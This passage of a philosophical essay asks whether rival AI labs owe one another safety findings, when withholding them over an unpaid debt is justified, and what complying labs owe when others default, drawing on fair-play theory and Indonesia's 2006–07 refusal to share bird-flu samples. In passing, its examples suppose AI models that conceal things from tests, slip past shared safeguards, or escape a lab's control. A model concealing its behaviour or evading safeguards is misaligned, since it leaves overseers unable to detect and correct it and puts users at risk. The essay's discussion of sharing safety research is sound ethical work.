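There is no cooperative scheme when one lab simply uses another's published paper. Simmons holds that parties aren't in such a scheme if they share no plan or purpose and aren't aware of cooperating. A may have published to build its reputation, to attract researchers, or because it wanted everyone to use the method. It set no conditions, so C could reasonably assume it owed nothing in return. This could change if labs developed a custom, like the one about shoes, that whoever builds on other labs' published safety research publishes its own. At present each lab decides for itself what to release, and many readers, such as university researchers and start-ups, have no thought of giving anything in return.

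The last case divides the philosophers. A and B share findings with each other, which makes B's systems less dangerous and C less likely to lose everything in a catastrophe that B causes. C did nothing to get this benefit and can't avoid it. Simmons would conclude that C owes nothing, because C, like the salesman in the tidy neighbourhood, hasn't accepted the benefit. Klosko and Cullity don't require acceptance, so for them the answer depends on the other conditions.

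One condition is that C gains enough from the sharing between A and B to cover the $100m it would spend on sharing its own findings with both. Suppose that C, like A, would lose $500bn in a catastrophe. If the sharing between A and B lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, it is worth $50m to C, which is too little. C would break even at 0.02 points. At 0.1 points it would gain $500m, which easily meets the condition.

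It also matters whether A and B are trying to protect C at all. If one of the fishermen's newly healthy fish has swallowed treasure, Cullity does not count the treasure as a benefit of the scheme, because the fishermen were not aiming at it. Klosko similarly sets aside "spillover" benefits, such as those people get from living next to a country with law and order. If A and B share findings only to improve their own products, C is like the people across the border. If they share to protect the whole industry from a catastrophe, C looks more like the fisherman who won't join in.

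Even then, it is doubtful that C owes findings. The others on the lake ask the fisherman, first of all, to stop polluting. Farmers, schoolteachers and many others are also safer because B is safer, but unlike them, C has systems that endanger everyone else. C most plainly owes the same care with those systems that A and B take with theirs. Arneson's extra condition also counts against a debt of findings, since A and B can offer C their own findings in return for cooperating.

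### Whether a lab sacrifices anything by doing its own research

C could object that A has sacrificed nothing. A studied concealment to make its own models safe, and would have done the same work if it had been the only lab in the world, so it can't call that work a contribution to other labs.

This objection is right about most of the research budget, and the example with three labs leaves that money out for a similar reason. But the objection doesn't apply to the staff time A spends on sharing or the lead it loses as a result, since A would not have given up either for its own purposes.

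A lab that uses the scheme's findings without contributing is unfair to A, even though A is better off for belonging to the scheme. Passengers buy tickets because they want to travel, not out of kindness to other passengers, and a fare-dodger is still unfair to them. Members of a cooperative scheme normally expect to gain from it, but they still make a sacrifice, because each would do even better by leaving the contributions to the others. In the example with three labs, A gives up $100m in this way when it does its part.

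The objection is stronger where A gains from sharing whatever the other labs do, because sharing is then not a sacrifice in any useful sense. This is the case if C's use of a finding lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 points. If it lowers the chance by only 0.002 points, A's sacrifice is its net loss of $40m, not the full $50m it spends. A lab therefore can't tell its investors that sharing with C pays for itself and then ask C to make up the loss.

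Sometimes part of a lab's research does count as a contribution to a shared scheme. Suppose labs A and B divide the work, with A studying concealment and B studying attacks on safeguards, and each relies on the other's results. A would have spent $30m studying concealment in its own models, but it spends $50m so that its test for concealment will also work on B's. The extra $20m is A's contribution. If lab C joins and takes both sets of results, it benefits from money that A would otherwise have kept or spent on something else.

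A would have to show what it would have done on its own, which only A knows, and its estimate will probably favor itself. Klosko cites research that people tend to rate their own performance too highly and to judge moral questions in ways that suit their interests. C has the same biases, so it will tend to think that A's work cost A nothing. It is easier to agree on costs that arise only because of the sharing, such as the hours A's engineers spent helping C.

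### Debts without a scheme

A might drop the appeal to fair play and argue more simply that C owes it something because C used something valuable that A had paid for, whether or not a cooperative scheme exists.

The best-known legal support for this idea is *International News Service v. Associated Press*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1918. The two companies were competing news services. International News Service copied Associated Press stories from public bulletin boards and early editions of newspapers, then telegraphed them to its own customers. Nobody owned the facts in the stories, and they had already appeared in print. The majority still ruled for the Associated Press because, it said, the competitor was trying to "reap where it has not sown". Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that knowledge is free for everyone to use once the person who has it chooses to share it.

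A's published test for concealment resembles the news in this case in that A paid for the work and C competes with A. But the majority protected news only against competitors and only while it was fresh, and courts have since confined the ruling to narrow circumstances. The Associated Press also could earn money from its stories only by letting newspapers print them, so copying directly threatened the income that paid for its reporters. A, by contrast, could have kept its test secret but chose to publish it.

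In *On Owning Information* (1992), the law professor Wendy Gordon connected the instinct behind the ruling with restitution, the branch of law that makes people give up gains it would be unjust for them to keep. Restitution usually gives nothing to people who provide benefits unasked, such as someone who paints a neighbour's house while he is away and then sends him a bill. Someone who copies information has a weaker defence than the neighbour, because the copier chose to use it. Gordon still thought the instinct needed firm limits, and proposed liability mainly for copying that would leave creators without enough incentive to do the work.

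Mark Lemley, another law professor, went further in *Property, Intellectual Property, and Free Riding* (2005). He argued that people constantly benefit from what others do without paying for it, and that this is mostly harmless. Homeowners can't charge passersby for enjoying their flowers, but they plant them anyway. Lemley thought people who create information need to earn enough to cover the cost of creating it, but aren't entitled to its full value to others.

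The method from the discussion of research incentives shows how much difference this makes. A won't develop it if its rivals can copy it freely, but a payment of a little over $30m would be enough to change its mind, even if B and C would each gain $80m from using the method. If safer systems alone were worth more to A than the $120m development cost, A would develop the method whatever its rivals did, and they would not need to pay anything.

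This is a good reason for labs to agree on payment before the research begins. But it doesn't show that C owes A for a paper A has already released, since A evidently had enough reason to do the work without C's money.

A would also have to accept the same claim against itself. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. If using a published idea created a debt, OpenAI, Anthropic and most of their competitors would owe Google a return on nearly every model they have built, and Google would owe the many researchers whose work its team had used. Cullity's test for the elves applies here too. If every lab had to trace each of its ideas to a source and give something in return, research would slow down, and A would probably be worse off along with the rest.

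C may still deserve some criticism for reading everything and publishing nothing. Cullity (2013), in *Free riding*, distinguishes using the term as a description from using it to accuse someone of wrongdoing. A lab that only reads its rivals' papers is, at most, a free rider in the descriptive sense. Other labs may think it ungenerous, but they can't claim that it owes them anything.

### What counts as a comparable return

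Suppose C does owe a debt, because it belongs to a forum with A and B and has used their research without sharing its own. As in the three-lab example, C has gained $160m overall, while A and B have each lost $20m. If C settled the debt in money, there are at least four amounts it might pay.

| C pays each of the others | A and B each end with | C ends with | What the payment achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
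| $20m | 0 | +$120m | A and B no longer lose by sharing |
| $50m | +$30m | +$60m | A and B recover what it cost to share with C |
| $60m | +$40m | +$40m | All three gain equally |
| $80m | +$60m | 0 | A and B do as well as if C had shared |

The $50m payment has the best support. Simmons holds that burdens should be proportional to benefits. If C pays $50m, it bears $100m for benefits worth $160m, while A and B, after C's refund, each bear $50m for benefits worth $80m, so all three pay the same amount per dollar of benefit. At $20m, C would pay much less per dollar than the others. At $80m, it would gain nothing from the scheme, and Klosko thinks a duty to contribute lapses when the burdens come close to the benefits.

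But C could share findings of its own instead of paying cash. Sharing its package with both rivals would cost it the same $100m, so C would again end $60m ahead. A and B would each receive findings worth $80m instead of $50m in cash, and would each end with $60m instead of $30m. So if C has findings, they are a better return than money, unless they duplicate what the others already know or C can't share them without giving away trade secrets worth far more than $50m.

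A return can take a different form from the benefit. In an example Klosko takes from the recent literature, a runner uses paths that his neighbours clean every Saturday. He doesn't help them clean, but he bakes them cakes every week. This seems acceptable. It is less clear that a mother who dislikes driving can give the other parents in her carpool a poem instead. Klosko asks that a return be roughly in proportion to the sacrifices of the people who provided the benefit, and that the recipient not have to give up more than the benefit was worth.

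People will disagree about whether a particular return meets these standards. When the providers can exclude someone, Klosko lets them decide. A guest who would rather play the cello at a potluck supper than bring a dish can ask the organisers beforehand, and stay at home if they refuse. A can likewise tell C what it would accept in exchange for an unpublished method, and C can turn the offer down. The providers have less say when the recipient had no choice. If Clara's neighbours trim the trees in her street and then tell her to paint the fire station red, they have considered only their own preferences, even if the painting is no harder than the trimming.

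Klosko thinks members of large schemes that provide something indispensable should settle these disagreements by a fair vote and then keep to the result. He is writing about citizens and states, but a forum faces a similar problem. If A and B write the rules without C, they will probably define a contribution as whatever they are good at producing. C should have a say in the definition before it is expected to meet it. But if every lab has one vote, a majority of small members could set themselves very light duties while the largest labs supply most of the findings.

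Small labs also raise the question of whether to measure a return by its worth or by the effort behind it. Suppose C is a tenth of A's size, with 30 safety researchers to A's 300, and a year of its findings is worth $8m to each rival, compared with $80m for A's. C has then returned a tenth of the worth it received from A, though it has made as much effort relative to its size.

The two measures agree more often than this suggests. If C has a tenth of A's business to protect, A's package may be worth only $8m to C as well, so a contribution in proportion to C's benefit would be about a tenth of A's, which is roughly what equal effort produces. The measures differ when a small lab gains as much as a large one, for example because A's method lets it launch a product that competes with A's. The small lab then owes more than equal effort would suggest, and it might reasonably make up the difference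 later, once the product has earned money.

Effort alone is a poor measure, because a lab can work hard on research that nobody else can use. But it helps distinguish a lab that has little to share because it is small from one that has little to share because it spends nothing on safety. The second lab has no excuse, because its fair share includes doing some research. A small lab can also choose work that its rivals need. For example, C could run A's concealment test on its own models and report where the test fails. This might take two engineers a week, and it would give A information that A can't get by testing only its own models.

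Whether C's debt is measured by its own benefit or by A's sacrifice matters most for hazard warnings. A warning that takes A an afternoon to write might save C from a disaster costing hundreds of millions of dollars. If C owed a return in proportion to its benefit, A could demand an enormous amount. If the debt is measured by A's sacrifice, C owes an afternoon's work and can repay it by being equally ready to warn A. C may then send nothing back for years and still owe nothing, if it never finds a weakness in A's systems.

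## Whether an unpaid debt justifies withholding

Suppose that C does owe A something, as a forum member that takes findings and contributes none. A now has a new finding that would make C's systems safer, and it wants to keep the finding back until C pays. A could argue as follows:

1. C owes A a return for the findings it has used.
2. C has not given A anything.
3. If someone hasn't given you what they owe you, you may keep back what you owe them.
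4. A's duty to share the new finding is a duty to C.
5. A may therefore keep the new finding back until C pays.

Steps 1 and 2 are true by assumption, and step 3 describes ordinary business practice. A supplier can refuse to send a shop its next delivery if the shop hasn't paid for the last one. Contract law in many countries lets one party suspend its side of a bargain when the other has seriously broken it.

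The weak point is step 4. If labs have a duty to share safety findings, that is largely because unsafe AI systems can hurt people, and most of the people C's systems could hurt have nothing to do with C's debt. This is the third-party objection to withholding. A plumber can refuse to mend a customer's tap until she pays for last month's work. But if he smells gas in her building, he can't keep quiet until she pays, because her neighbours owe him nothing.

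The harm to outsiders can easily exceed the harm to the debtor. In the earlier example, a method that cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points was worth $200m to the public. Suppose C owes A $50m, and A withholds this method to make C pay. C loses the $80m it would have gained from using the method, and another $10m because it has $500bn of its own at stake in a catastrophe. The public loses $200m, more than twice C's total loss of $90m.

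C deserves more of the blame than A, since C runs the dangerous system and could end the dispute by settling its debt. But A may still have a duty to share the research, just as a passer-by should pull a drowning child out of the water even if somebody else pushed her in.

A might also point out that collecting any debt can hurt bystanders. When the supplier stops delivering, the shop may have to lay off staff who had no part in the unpaid bill, so harm to third parties doesn't always make withholding wrong. But the supplier has no separate duty to keep the staff employed. If A has a separate duty to protect the public from dangerous AI systems, it can't disregard harm to the public the way the supplier disregards harm to the staff.

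### Natural duties and obligations of fairness

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999) distinguishes obligations, which people take on by doing something, from natural duties, which bind them whatever they have done. People acquire obligations by making promises, taking public office or accepting the benefits of a just scheme. Rawls tries to explain all obligations by the principle of fairness, his version of the principle of fair play. His examples of natural duties include not harming others, not causing unnecessary suffering, and helping someone in need or danger.

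| | Obligation of fairness | Natural duty |
|---|---|---|
| What it depends on | A voluntary act, such as accepting a scheme's benefits | No voluntary act |
| What settles its content | The rules of the scheme or practice | Usually no institution's rules |
| Who can claim it | The people who cooperate in the scheme | People generally |
| Example for lab A | Sending the forum the reports its rules require | Telling C about a flaw that endangers C's users |

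Rawls does not discuss whether one party's default releases another, but his distinction suggests an answer. A's obligations under the forum's rules are to the labs that cooperate in it. C takes findings without contributing, so A's obligation to C may lapse, although A still owes its share to B. The rules settle what each member must do, so if they entitle every member to all findings until the forum suspends it, A should ask the forum to suspend C before withholding findings from it.

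C's default does not cancel a natural duty in this way, because A owes that duty to the people C's systems endanger, and it never depended on C's behaviour. Rawls remarks that nobody can excuse cruelty by saying they never promised to be kind, and A likewise can't excuse leaving people in danger by saying that C broke a promise.

A natural duty and an obligation often require the same act, a possibility Rawls notes. A forum member that sends a hazard warning probably has both. If C stops cooperating, A may no longer owe C the warning as a fellow member, but A still has to consider C's users.

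Rawls thinks the natural duty to help binds people only if they can help without excessive risk or loss, so A doesn't have to share if doing so would cost it too much. This excuse doesn't depend on C's debt, since A could use it against a rival that had always paid. But payment still has a legitimate role, because C could cover enough of A's costs that the loss is no longer excessive. A company worth $500bn would struggle to call a cost of $50m excessive, but a lab close to bankruptcy might not be able to afford it.

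A may also have helped create the danger, for example if C built its system with a technique that A published to make models more capable. Rawls thinks that duties not to harm people plausibly outweigh duties to help them when the two are clearly distinct, though he adds that often they aren't. If A's technique made C's system dangerous, withholding the remedy is closer to harming people than to failing to help them, so the unpaid debt is an even weaker excuse.

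Rawls is writing about individuals. He says that international law should get states to recognise natural duties, but he doesn't extend the idea to companies here. Someone who thinks a company has duties only to its shareholders will reject the argument, but would probably also reject its premise that there is a duty to share.

### Three questions for a lab that wants to withhold

A lab's obligation to share a finding often comes partly from a reciprocal arrangement with other labs and partly from a duty to the public, so a lab whose rival hasn't reciprocated needs a way to judge particular cases. It can ask who would be harmed if it withheld the finding, whether it could share now and seek what it is owed later, and whether withholding is proportionate to the debt.

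The debt may well justify withholding if only C would suffer, through wasted work or lost sales. But if much of the harm would fall on other people, A would be making them suffer for C's default.

A could send the finding now with a note of what it expects in return, then claim that return later by sending an invoice, asking the forum to rule, or telling other labs and the press that C hasn't reciprocated. This works best if the labs have agreed beforehand on what C will owe and someone other than C can enforce it. A loses some bargaining power because C already has the finding. But it can still refuse C other things whose absence would hurt only C, as the plumber does when he reports the gas leak but leaves the tap dripping.

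Whether A's response is proportionate depends on what it demands as well as what it withholds. If C owes A $50m, A can't reasonably demand the $160m that C has gained from the forum. A also shouldn't refuse C everything permanently after one missed contribution. C should be able to end the dispute by paying what it owes. Proportion also protects the debtor. The plumber would have to report the gas leak even if his customer lived alone, because her life is worth far more than the bill.

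The table applies these questions to three things A might withhold.

| What A might withhold | Who bears the harm | Can A claim the return afterwards? | Is withholding proportionate? | May A withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that certain prompts disable C's safeguards | C's users and the people attackers could harm | Yes, and there is little to claim | No | No |
| A test for concealment that costs $50m to share | C and the public | Yes, if C has agreed a price | Only if the price is fair and the danger small | Sometimes |
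| Routine engineering help | Mostly C | Not easily, because nobody has priced the hours | Yes | Yes |

Even bargaining over the warning does harm, because if the two companies' lawyers take two weeks to agree on terms, attackers have two more weeks to find the prompts. A might reasonably wait a day or two if the same prompts worked on its own model and C might leak them, but that reason would apply whether or not C owed A anything.

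The test for concealment is harder to decide about. A could offer the test to C for $50m, which covers A's costs and leaves C $30m better off. If C refuses, A has to consider how much danger the refusal creates for everyone else. A can't easily justify withholding the test over a $50m debt if the public stands to lose $200m, as in the example above, but it has a reasonable case for waiting if the public stands to lose only $40m.

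A may also be able to help C without sharing the test, by running it on C's released model and telling C the results. C would then know whether its model was concealing anything, the public would get part of the protection, and A could still bargain with the test. Some tests require access to a model's internal workings, so C might have to give A's engineers that access. If C refuses, it bears much more of the responsibility for the danger that remains.

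Suppose A's engineers also spend two days a month helping C install safety tools. A may withhold this help until C's engineers do something comparable, since the main effect is to slow C's staff down. But A may not withhold help in an emergency. If C has lost control of a model and A's engineers know how to shut it down, their help protects the public just as a warning would.

### When withholding is the only lever

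Sharing first and claiming the debt later is much less attractive if nobody will enforce the claim. Suppose the debtor is rich, no court or forum will hear the case, and the creditor has only one thing the debtor wants. Once the creditor shares it, the creditor has to rely on the goodwill of a party that has been exploiting it. The debtor can meanwhile argue, correctly, that withholding would endanger the public, and so get what it wants without settling the debt. A strict rule against withholding therefore favours parties powerful enough to avoid reciprocating.

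The creditor may also have people of its own to protect. Then there are innocent third parties on both sides, and sharing without conditions might leave some of them in danger indefinitely. Indonesia's health minister made a similar argument during a dispute over bird flu.

### Indonesia's refusal to share bird flu samples

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that sometimes infects people. In the mid-2000s, governments feared it would mutate, spread easily between people and cause a pandemic. *Viral Sovereignty* (Hong, 2018) states that Indonesia reported 116 human cases between July 2005 and December 2007, more than any other country, and that 81% of them were fatal.

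For decades, countries had sent flu samples free of charge to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories studied how the viruses were changing, a WHO committee chose the strains for the next vaccines, and manufacturers made the vaccines. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007) reports that companies typically made 250 to 300 million doses a year and that most recipients lived in rich countries.

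In 2006 a journalist told Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, that an Australian company was trying to develop a vaccine from an Indonesian sample. *Haggling over viruses* (Elbe, 2010) reports that WHO guidelines required the country of origin's consent before a sample left WHO's network. Western companies then offered Indonesia the new vaccines at commercial prices, which the government said it could not afford for more than 220 million people. *Indonesian avian flu stance reveals potential weakness in global system* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2007) quotes an Indonesian official complaining of an "unfair mechanism".

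Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples in December 2006. It wanted a formal transfer agreement that recognised the viruses as Indonesian, and better access to vaccines and other benefits for developing countries. Supari later wrote that she had used the samples as leverage because she "had nothing" and her country was no superpower, but rich countries needed the virus. She also recalled trying to buy the antiviral drug Tamiflu in 2005, when Indonesians were already falling ill. By her account, Western countries with no human cases had bought up the supply.

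In February 2007 WHO offered Supari a laboratory upgrade and as much vaccine as Indonesia needed. She refused because she wanted Indonesia to receive vaccines by right, not as charity. This makes the refusal harder to assess. The offer would have met much of Indonesia's own claim, so from then on she was withholding samples mainly to change the rules for developing countries in general. But a gift leaves the recipient dependent on the giver, and WHO's network had just ignored a guideline meant to protect Indonesia.

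Critics mostly worried about people outside the dispute. Garrett and Fidler argued that the world needed to check each new flu virus for mutations that would help it spread, and they called the refusal potentially dangerous for global public health. The US delegation to the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, said in May 2007 that all countries had a responsibility to share samples without preconditions. Mike Leavitt, the US health secretary, wrote that "World health should not be the subject of barter" and predicted that the demands would never end. Elbe points out that this position also suited the United States, which wanted to keep its access to samples.

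*Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008) defended Indonesia by appealing to transparency, fairness between rich and poor countries, and a country's sovereignty over its biological materials. Many developing countries supported Indonesia, but Elbe notes that none of them formally refused to share samples.

The critics' case is stronger for samples used to track the virus than for samples used to make vaccines. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler 2008) reports that laboratories used the samples for both purposes, and that Indonesia withheld them for both. Samples for tracking the virus are like hazard warnings. If the virus had started to spread between people, a delay in sharing them would have endangered everyone, including the poor countries Indonesia was speaking for. Samples for vaccine makers are closer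 to a safety method, because companies use them to develop a product to sell.

On the three questions above, Indonesia had a good case for refusing samples to vaccine makers but a weak one for refusing them to scientists watching for a pandemic. It could not easily supply only the scientists, because the same sample served both purposes and the network had already passed samples on without permission. Indonesia needed an agreement that controlled what happened to samples after it sent them.

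In September 2007 Indonesia sent WHO some samples connected with two deaths in Bali, but the dispute continued. H5N1 did not cause a pandemic during the standoff. Supari could not have known this in advance, so the outcome does not show that the risk was worth taking.

### Sharing first and claiming later

During the 2009 swine flu (H1N1) pandemic, countries sent virus samples to WHO without asking for anything in return, according to *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (Fidler, 2010). Rich countries then bought almost all the vaccine that companies could make.

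Governments and manufacturers pledged donations to poorer countries, but the governments did so only after learning that the virus was mild and that one dose was enough for an adult. In September, the United States promised 10% of its vaccine purchases, but when it faced shortages in late October, its health secretary said that Americans at risk would have to come first. WHO and the developing countries could do little except appeal to fairness.

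This supports Supari's view that a moral claim isn't worth much if nothing backs it. But it doesn't follow that a country has to withhold samples when people are in danger. It could secure the claim beforehand, so that nothing is left to negotiate when an outbreak begins.

WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2011) commits governments to share dangerous flu viruses and the resulting benefits "on an equal footing". Countries should rapidly send samples from all human cases, as far as feasible. One standard agreement covers transfers between laboratories in WHO's network, and another covers companies and other recipients outside it. WHO also has to track where the samples go. This largely deals with the difficulty Indonesia had faced, since a country can now help scientists track a virus without giving vaccine makers free use of it.

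The return comes in several forms. Companies that use the network must together pay half its annual running costs, or about $28m at the 2010 figure of $56.5m. WHO was to build an initial stockpile of 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, with 50 million for countries facing the first outbreaks and 100 million for developing countries once a pandemic began. WHO's Q&A page *Influenza* adds that supply agreements signed in advance entitle WHO to fixed percentages of companies' vaccines, antivirals and diagnostic products when the next pandemic comes.

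Under the framework, WHO is to distribute the benefits according to risk and need rather than the samples each country sends. A country with no cases to report could therefore still receive vaccine, which partly answers Leavitt's complaint about barter.

The World Health Assembly adopted the framework unanimously in May 2011, but it gave Indonesia and its supporters less than they wanted. The stockpile relies first on donations, and governments need only urge companies to charge poor countries lower prices. The framework covers only flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. In *One world, one health*, a discussion among scientists, Horby credits Indonesia's refusal with forcing people to think about fair sharing, while Peiris calls the framework a start that hasn't completely solved the problem.

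Governments are still arguing about how to share pathogens that cause other diseases. They adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its rules on sharing pathogens for later. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that developing countries want users of the samples to sign enforceable contracts, which rich countries have resisted. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that in November 2026 governments hoped to finish the rules by May 2027.

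Rival labs could similarly agree to share warnings immediately and to have every lab that uses the others' methods pay a yearly contribution based on its size. If C missed a payment, A would have a definite claim against it and could press that claim without delaying a warning.

### How labs differ from Indonesia

A's position is better than Indonesia's in two respects. A paid for the research behind its finding, whereas Fidler points out that the virus entered Indonesia from outside and was not a product of Indonesian investment. A can also stop sharing with C while continuing to share with B, whereas Indonesia withheld samples from the whole WHO network, though its complaint was mainly about vaccine makers and rich countries.

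But A usually wants its return for less urgent reasons. Indonesia was asking for vaccines against a disease that was killing its people. If A wants $50m from C, the money mainly benefits A's shareholders, and nobody is likely to die because it arrives late. A has a better argument if it wants a safety finding from C that would protect A's users, since people would then be at risk on both sides.

A leading lab can rarely claim that withholding is its only means of pressure. It can write terms into a contract before it shares, sue C if it breaks them, lobby for legislation, or stop lending C its engineers. A small lab is closer to Indonesia's position. Suppose it has 30 researchers, has no money for a lawsuit, and knows nothing a giant rival wants except how to break into that rival's model. It has a better excuse for withholding than A does, but its small size doesn't protect the people an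 attacker could harm. It should warn the rival about the vulnerability and then publicly press for something in return, while keeping back any methods whose absence would hurt only the rival.

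## How much a lab must share when others share less

A lab that has lost patience with C might argue that three labs had a job to do together, that it has done its third, and that C's refusal can't oblige it to do more. This is a more modest complaint than claiming that C's failure to share cancels the lab's own duty to the public. Philosophers have debated similar complaints for decades, mostly in discussions of famine relief.

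### A limit on what other people's failures can demand

Suppose ten people can each afford to give $1,000 to a relief fund that needs $10,000, and four of them refuse. If the other six have a duty to do as much good as they can, they must each give about $1,667 to cover the full amount. The fewer people give, the more each giver owes, until giving another dollar would hurt the giver as much as it would help anyone else.

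Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, objected to this. He argued that principles of beneficence (the duty to do good to others) "should not demand more of agents as expected compliance" by other people falls. He calls this the compliance condition. Under it, the six givers still owe $1,000 each, the same as if all ten had given, though they may give more.

Murphy's condition rests on his view that beneficence is a project people share, rather than an aim each person has separately. Someone with a part in a shared project can stop once they have done that part, whereas someone whose own aim was to end the famine would have reason to keep giving until it ended, even if others dropped out.

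Murphy (2000) uses the condition in *Moral demands in nonideal theory* to explain the common complaint that it is absurdly demanding to require people always to do the most good they can. He traces the apparent absurdity mainly to partial compliance, because the principle makes people who comply do more to make up for people who don't. DiGiovanni's master's thesis on this view, *Against Collective Consequentialism*, argues that an appeal to fairness doesn't adequately answer the complaint. Even a fair share can be too much, since a lab with 30 researchers might struggle to contribute its full share even if every rival did its part.

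The compliance condition stops A's duty from growing when C defaults, but it doesn't by itself let A do less than its original share. It limits only how much A must sacrifice, and within that limit Murphy still requires people to do the most good they can. So A can't simply direct its effort towards the rivals it likes. If C is the least careful lab, A may do the most good by sharing with C.

### Three ways to count A's share

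In the example with three labs, a package of findings costs its sender $50m per recipient and is worth $80m to each recipient, so every lab ends $60m ahead if all three share. If C shares nothing, how much A must share depends on what should stay the same despite C's default. The figures below exclude what A gains when its rivals' systems become safer.

If A's contribution stays the same, A still spends $100m but receives only B's package, worth $80m, so it loses $20m. If A's final position stays the same, A may stop sharing once its net gain falls to the $60m it would have made under full compliance, so it only has to spend $20m. If the total contribution stays the same, A and B must replace the $100m that C should have spent, so each spends $150m and loses $70m.

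| What C's default leaves unchanged | A spends if only C defaults | A's gain or loss | A spends if B defaults too | A's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's contribution | $100m | −$20m | $100m | −$100m |
| A's final position | $20m | +$60m | 0 | 0 |
| The total contribution | $150m | −$70m | $300m | −$300m |

If B also defaults, A receives nothing and can't reach $60m whatever it does. A rule that protects A's final position therefore requires nothing of A, while a rule that protects the total requires A to do the work of three labs.

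The $70m loss depends on the assumption that the extra work by A and B protects people outside the labs and brings A and B nothing. If A and B could instead give each other findings as good as the ones C withheld, each would receive $160m, spend $150m and end $10m ahead. But someone would first have to do the research behind those findings, and the example leaves that out, so the real cost might be far higher.

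Murphy's principle could support either of the two lower figures. Stated briefly, it requires people to promote the good only as far as it would require if everyone complied, which suggests that A should spend its original $100m. His more technical statement seems to favour $20m, because it doesn't require anyone to become worse off than they would be if everyone complied from then on. A would have had C's package under full compliance, so losing it counts towards what A has already given up.

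In the famine example, the two readings give the same answer. Givers get nothing from one another's gifts, so a giver who has paid $1,000 is $1,000 worse off whether or not the others pay. But labs use one another's findings, so C's failure to share costs A $80m before A has shared anything.

When A and B both follow a rule that protects each lab's final position, C's default can also excuse them from sharing with each other, even if neither wants to stop. Suppose B shares its package with A. A now has findings worth $80m and need spend only $20m on sharing. Even if A spends all of that on B, B receives findings worth just $32m, less than the $60m it would have gained under full compliance. B therefore didn't have to share, and without B's package, A doesn't have to either. They could still trade and gain $30m each, but no one outside the two labs could claim that they had a duty to.

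Keeping A's contribution the same makes more sense. If C belongs to a forum with A and B, A already has a claim against C for the missing $80m. If A also deducts that sum from what it gives, it passes its loss on to people who had no part in the default. A's best counterargument is that it could afford $100m only because it expected $160m back. Like any argument that a duty costs too much, this is more convincing from a lab close to bankruptcy than from a company worth $500bn.

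### Gaps that nobody else can fill

If one donor withholds $1,000, another can fully replace it by giving $1,000 more. Safety findings are less interchangeable, so labs A and B sometimes can't make up for what another lab withholds, however hard they try.

Other labs can replace some of C's methods. If C has developed a test for concealment and keeps it secret, A can develop its own, but then both labs pay for the same research. C could have shared its test for $50m per recipient, while A might need a year to work out how to build one.

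A and B can't replace what C knows about its own systems. They can test C's released models, but they can't examine its unreleased ones or read its logs of internal accidents. If C's engineers have seen a model get around a safeguard that all three labs use, A and B may learn of the weakness only when the same thing happens to them. C may also have found a flaw in A's model that A doesn't know exists. A could hire more testers, but they wouldn't know where to look.

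This limits any duty to take up the slack, since A can't have a duty to share what it doesn't know. A could do other work that protects the same people, such as testing C's released model more thoroughly or building defences that work even if C's safeguards fail. But A would have to judge how much protection C's findings would have given, which is hard without seeing them.

The same reasoning makes A's own share more important. If A stops reporting its accidents because C never reports any, B can't fill that gap by sharing more, since A may have information that nobody else has. This differs from charity, where other donors can replace the money when one stops giving.

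### Whether those who comply must do more

Two children are drowning in a pond, and each of two adults nearby could easily save one. One adult walks away. The other pulls out the nearest child and could go back for the second with little hardship beyond a few more minutes in cold water.

Her fair share was one child, because that is all she would have had to do if the other adult had helped. The compliance condition therefore seems to permit her to go home, but hardly anyone believes that she may. Bajaj (2019), in *The weight of fairness*, calls the rule that nobody ever has to make up for what others fail to do "Fair Shares", and objects that in many cases leaving people in dire need would show callous disregard.

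Murphy could reply that we are judging the woman's character. Someone who can watch a child drown because she has done her share is frighteningly cold, and we may condemn her for that without believing she owed a second rescue. But this reply doesn't solve the problem, because if we would condemn her for leaving, it is strange to add that she had no duty to stay.

A better reply is that emergencies fall under a separate duty of rescue, and that the compliance condition covers only the long-term work of improving other people's lives. That would let Murphy keep his limit on yearly gifts to a relief fund while requiring the second rescue. The same distinction would apply to safety findings. A flaw that attackers could use next week is an emergency, whereas a year's improvements to testing methods look more like giving to the fund. Suppose A and B each find the same two flaws in C's model and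 agree to report one each, but B doesn't report its flaw. A then has to report both, because people are in danger and the second report takes an afternoon.

The blog post *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) questions the fairness argument made by Murphy's defenders, that we shouldn't have to suffer because other people behave badly. The post argues that this also applies to the people who need help, who stand to lose much more. When some people don't do their share, somebody innocent will bear the burden, and if those who comply never have to take on any of it, it all falls on the people in need.

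Michael Ridge made a related argument in 2010 that those who comply should divide the shortfall fairly. An equal division isn't always fair. If C leaves $100m of work undone and B is a tenth of A's size, an equal split would cost B $50m, while a split in proportion to size would cost A about $91m and B about $9m. Dividing the shortfall fairly addresses the worry that the most willing lab will end up with all of it, but leaves open how much of it the labs should bear in total.

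In *Taking up the slack?*, Miller (2013) considers cases where many agents could together avert a harm and can divide the responsibility fairly, so that each knows its part. He denies that justice requires those who have done their part to do the rest, because the agents who defaulted are still responsible for it. If the adult by the pond walks away, he is still responsible for saving the second child. This fits the view that A's contribution is fixed, since C's package remains C's responsibility. A duty of justice is usually one that other people may insist on, so someone can accept Miller's claim and still think that A would be heartless to refuse more help.

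*Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) also treats responsibility as the important question. It argues that critics of very demanding moral theories don't help their case by saying it is unfair to have to sacrifice more when others do less than they should. Their objection makes more sense, it argues, as a complaint about how much these theories make each person responsible for. Likewise, A might object less to the money than to the idea that it is responsible for whatever goes wrong at its rivals.

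In 2014, Anja Karnein granted that taking up the slack is unfair and that responsibility stays with the defaulters. She argued that there is sometimes a duty to do it anyway, because what we owe to people in need is separate from our relation to others who share the duty. It makes no difference to the second child which adult was meant to save her. In 2016, Zofia Stemplowska also defended a duty to take up the slack when people in dire need won't get help otherwise.

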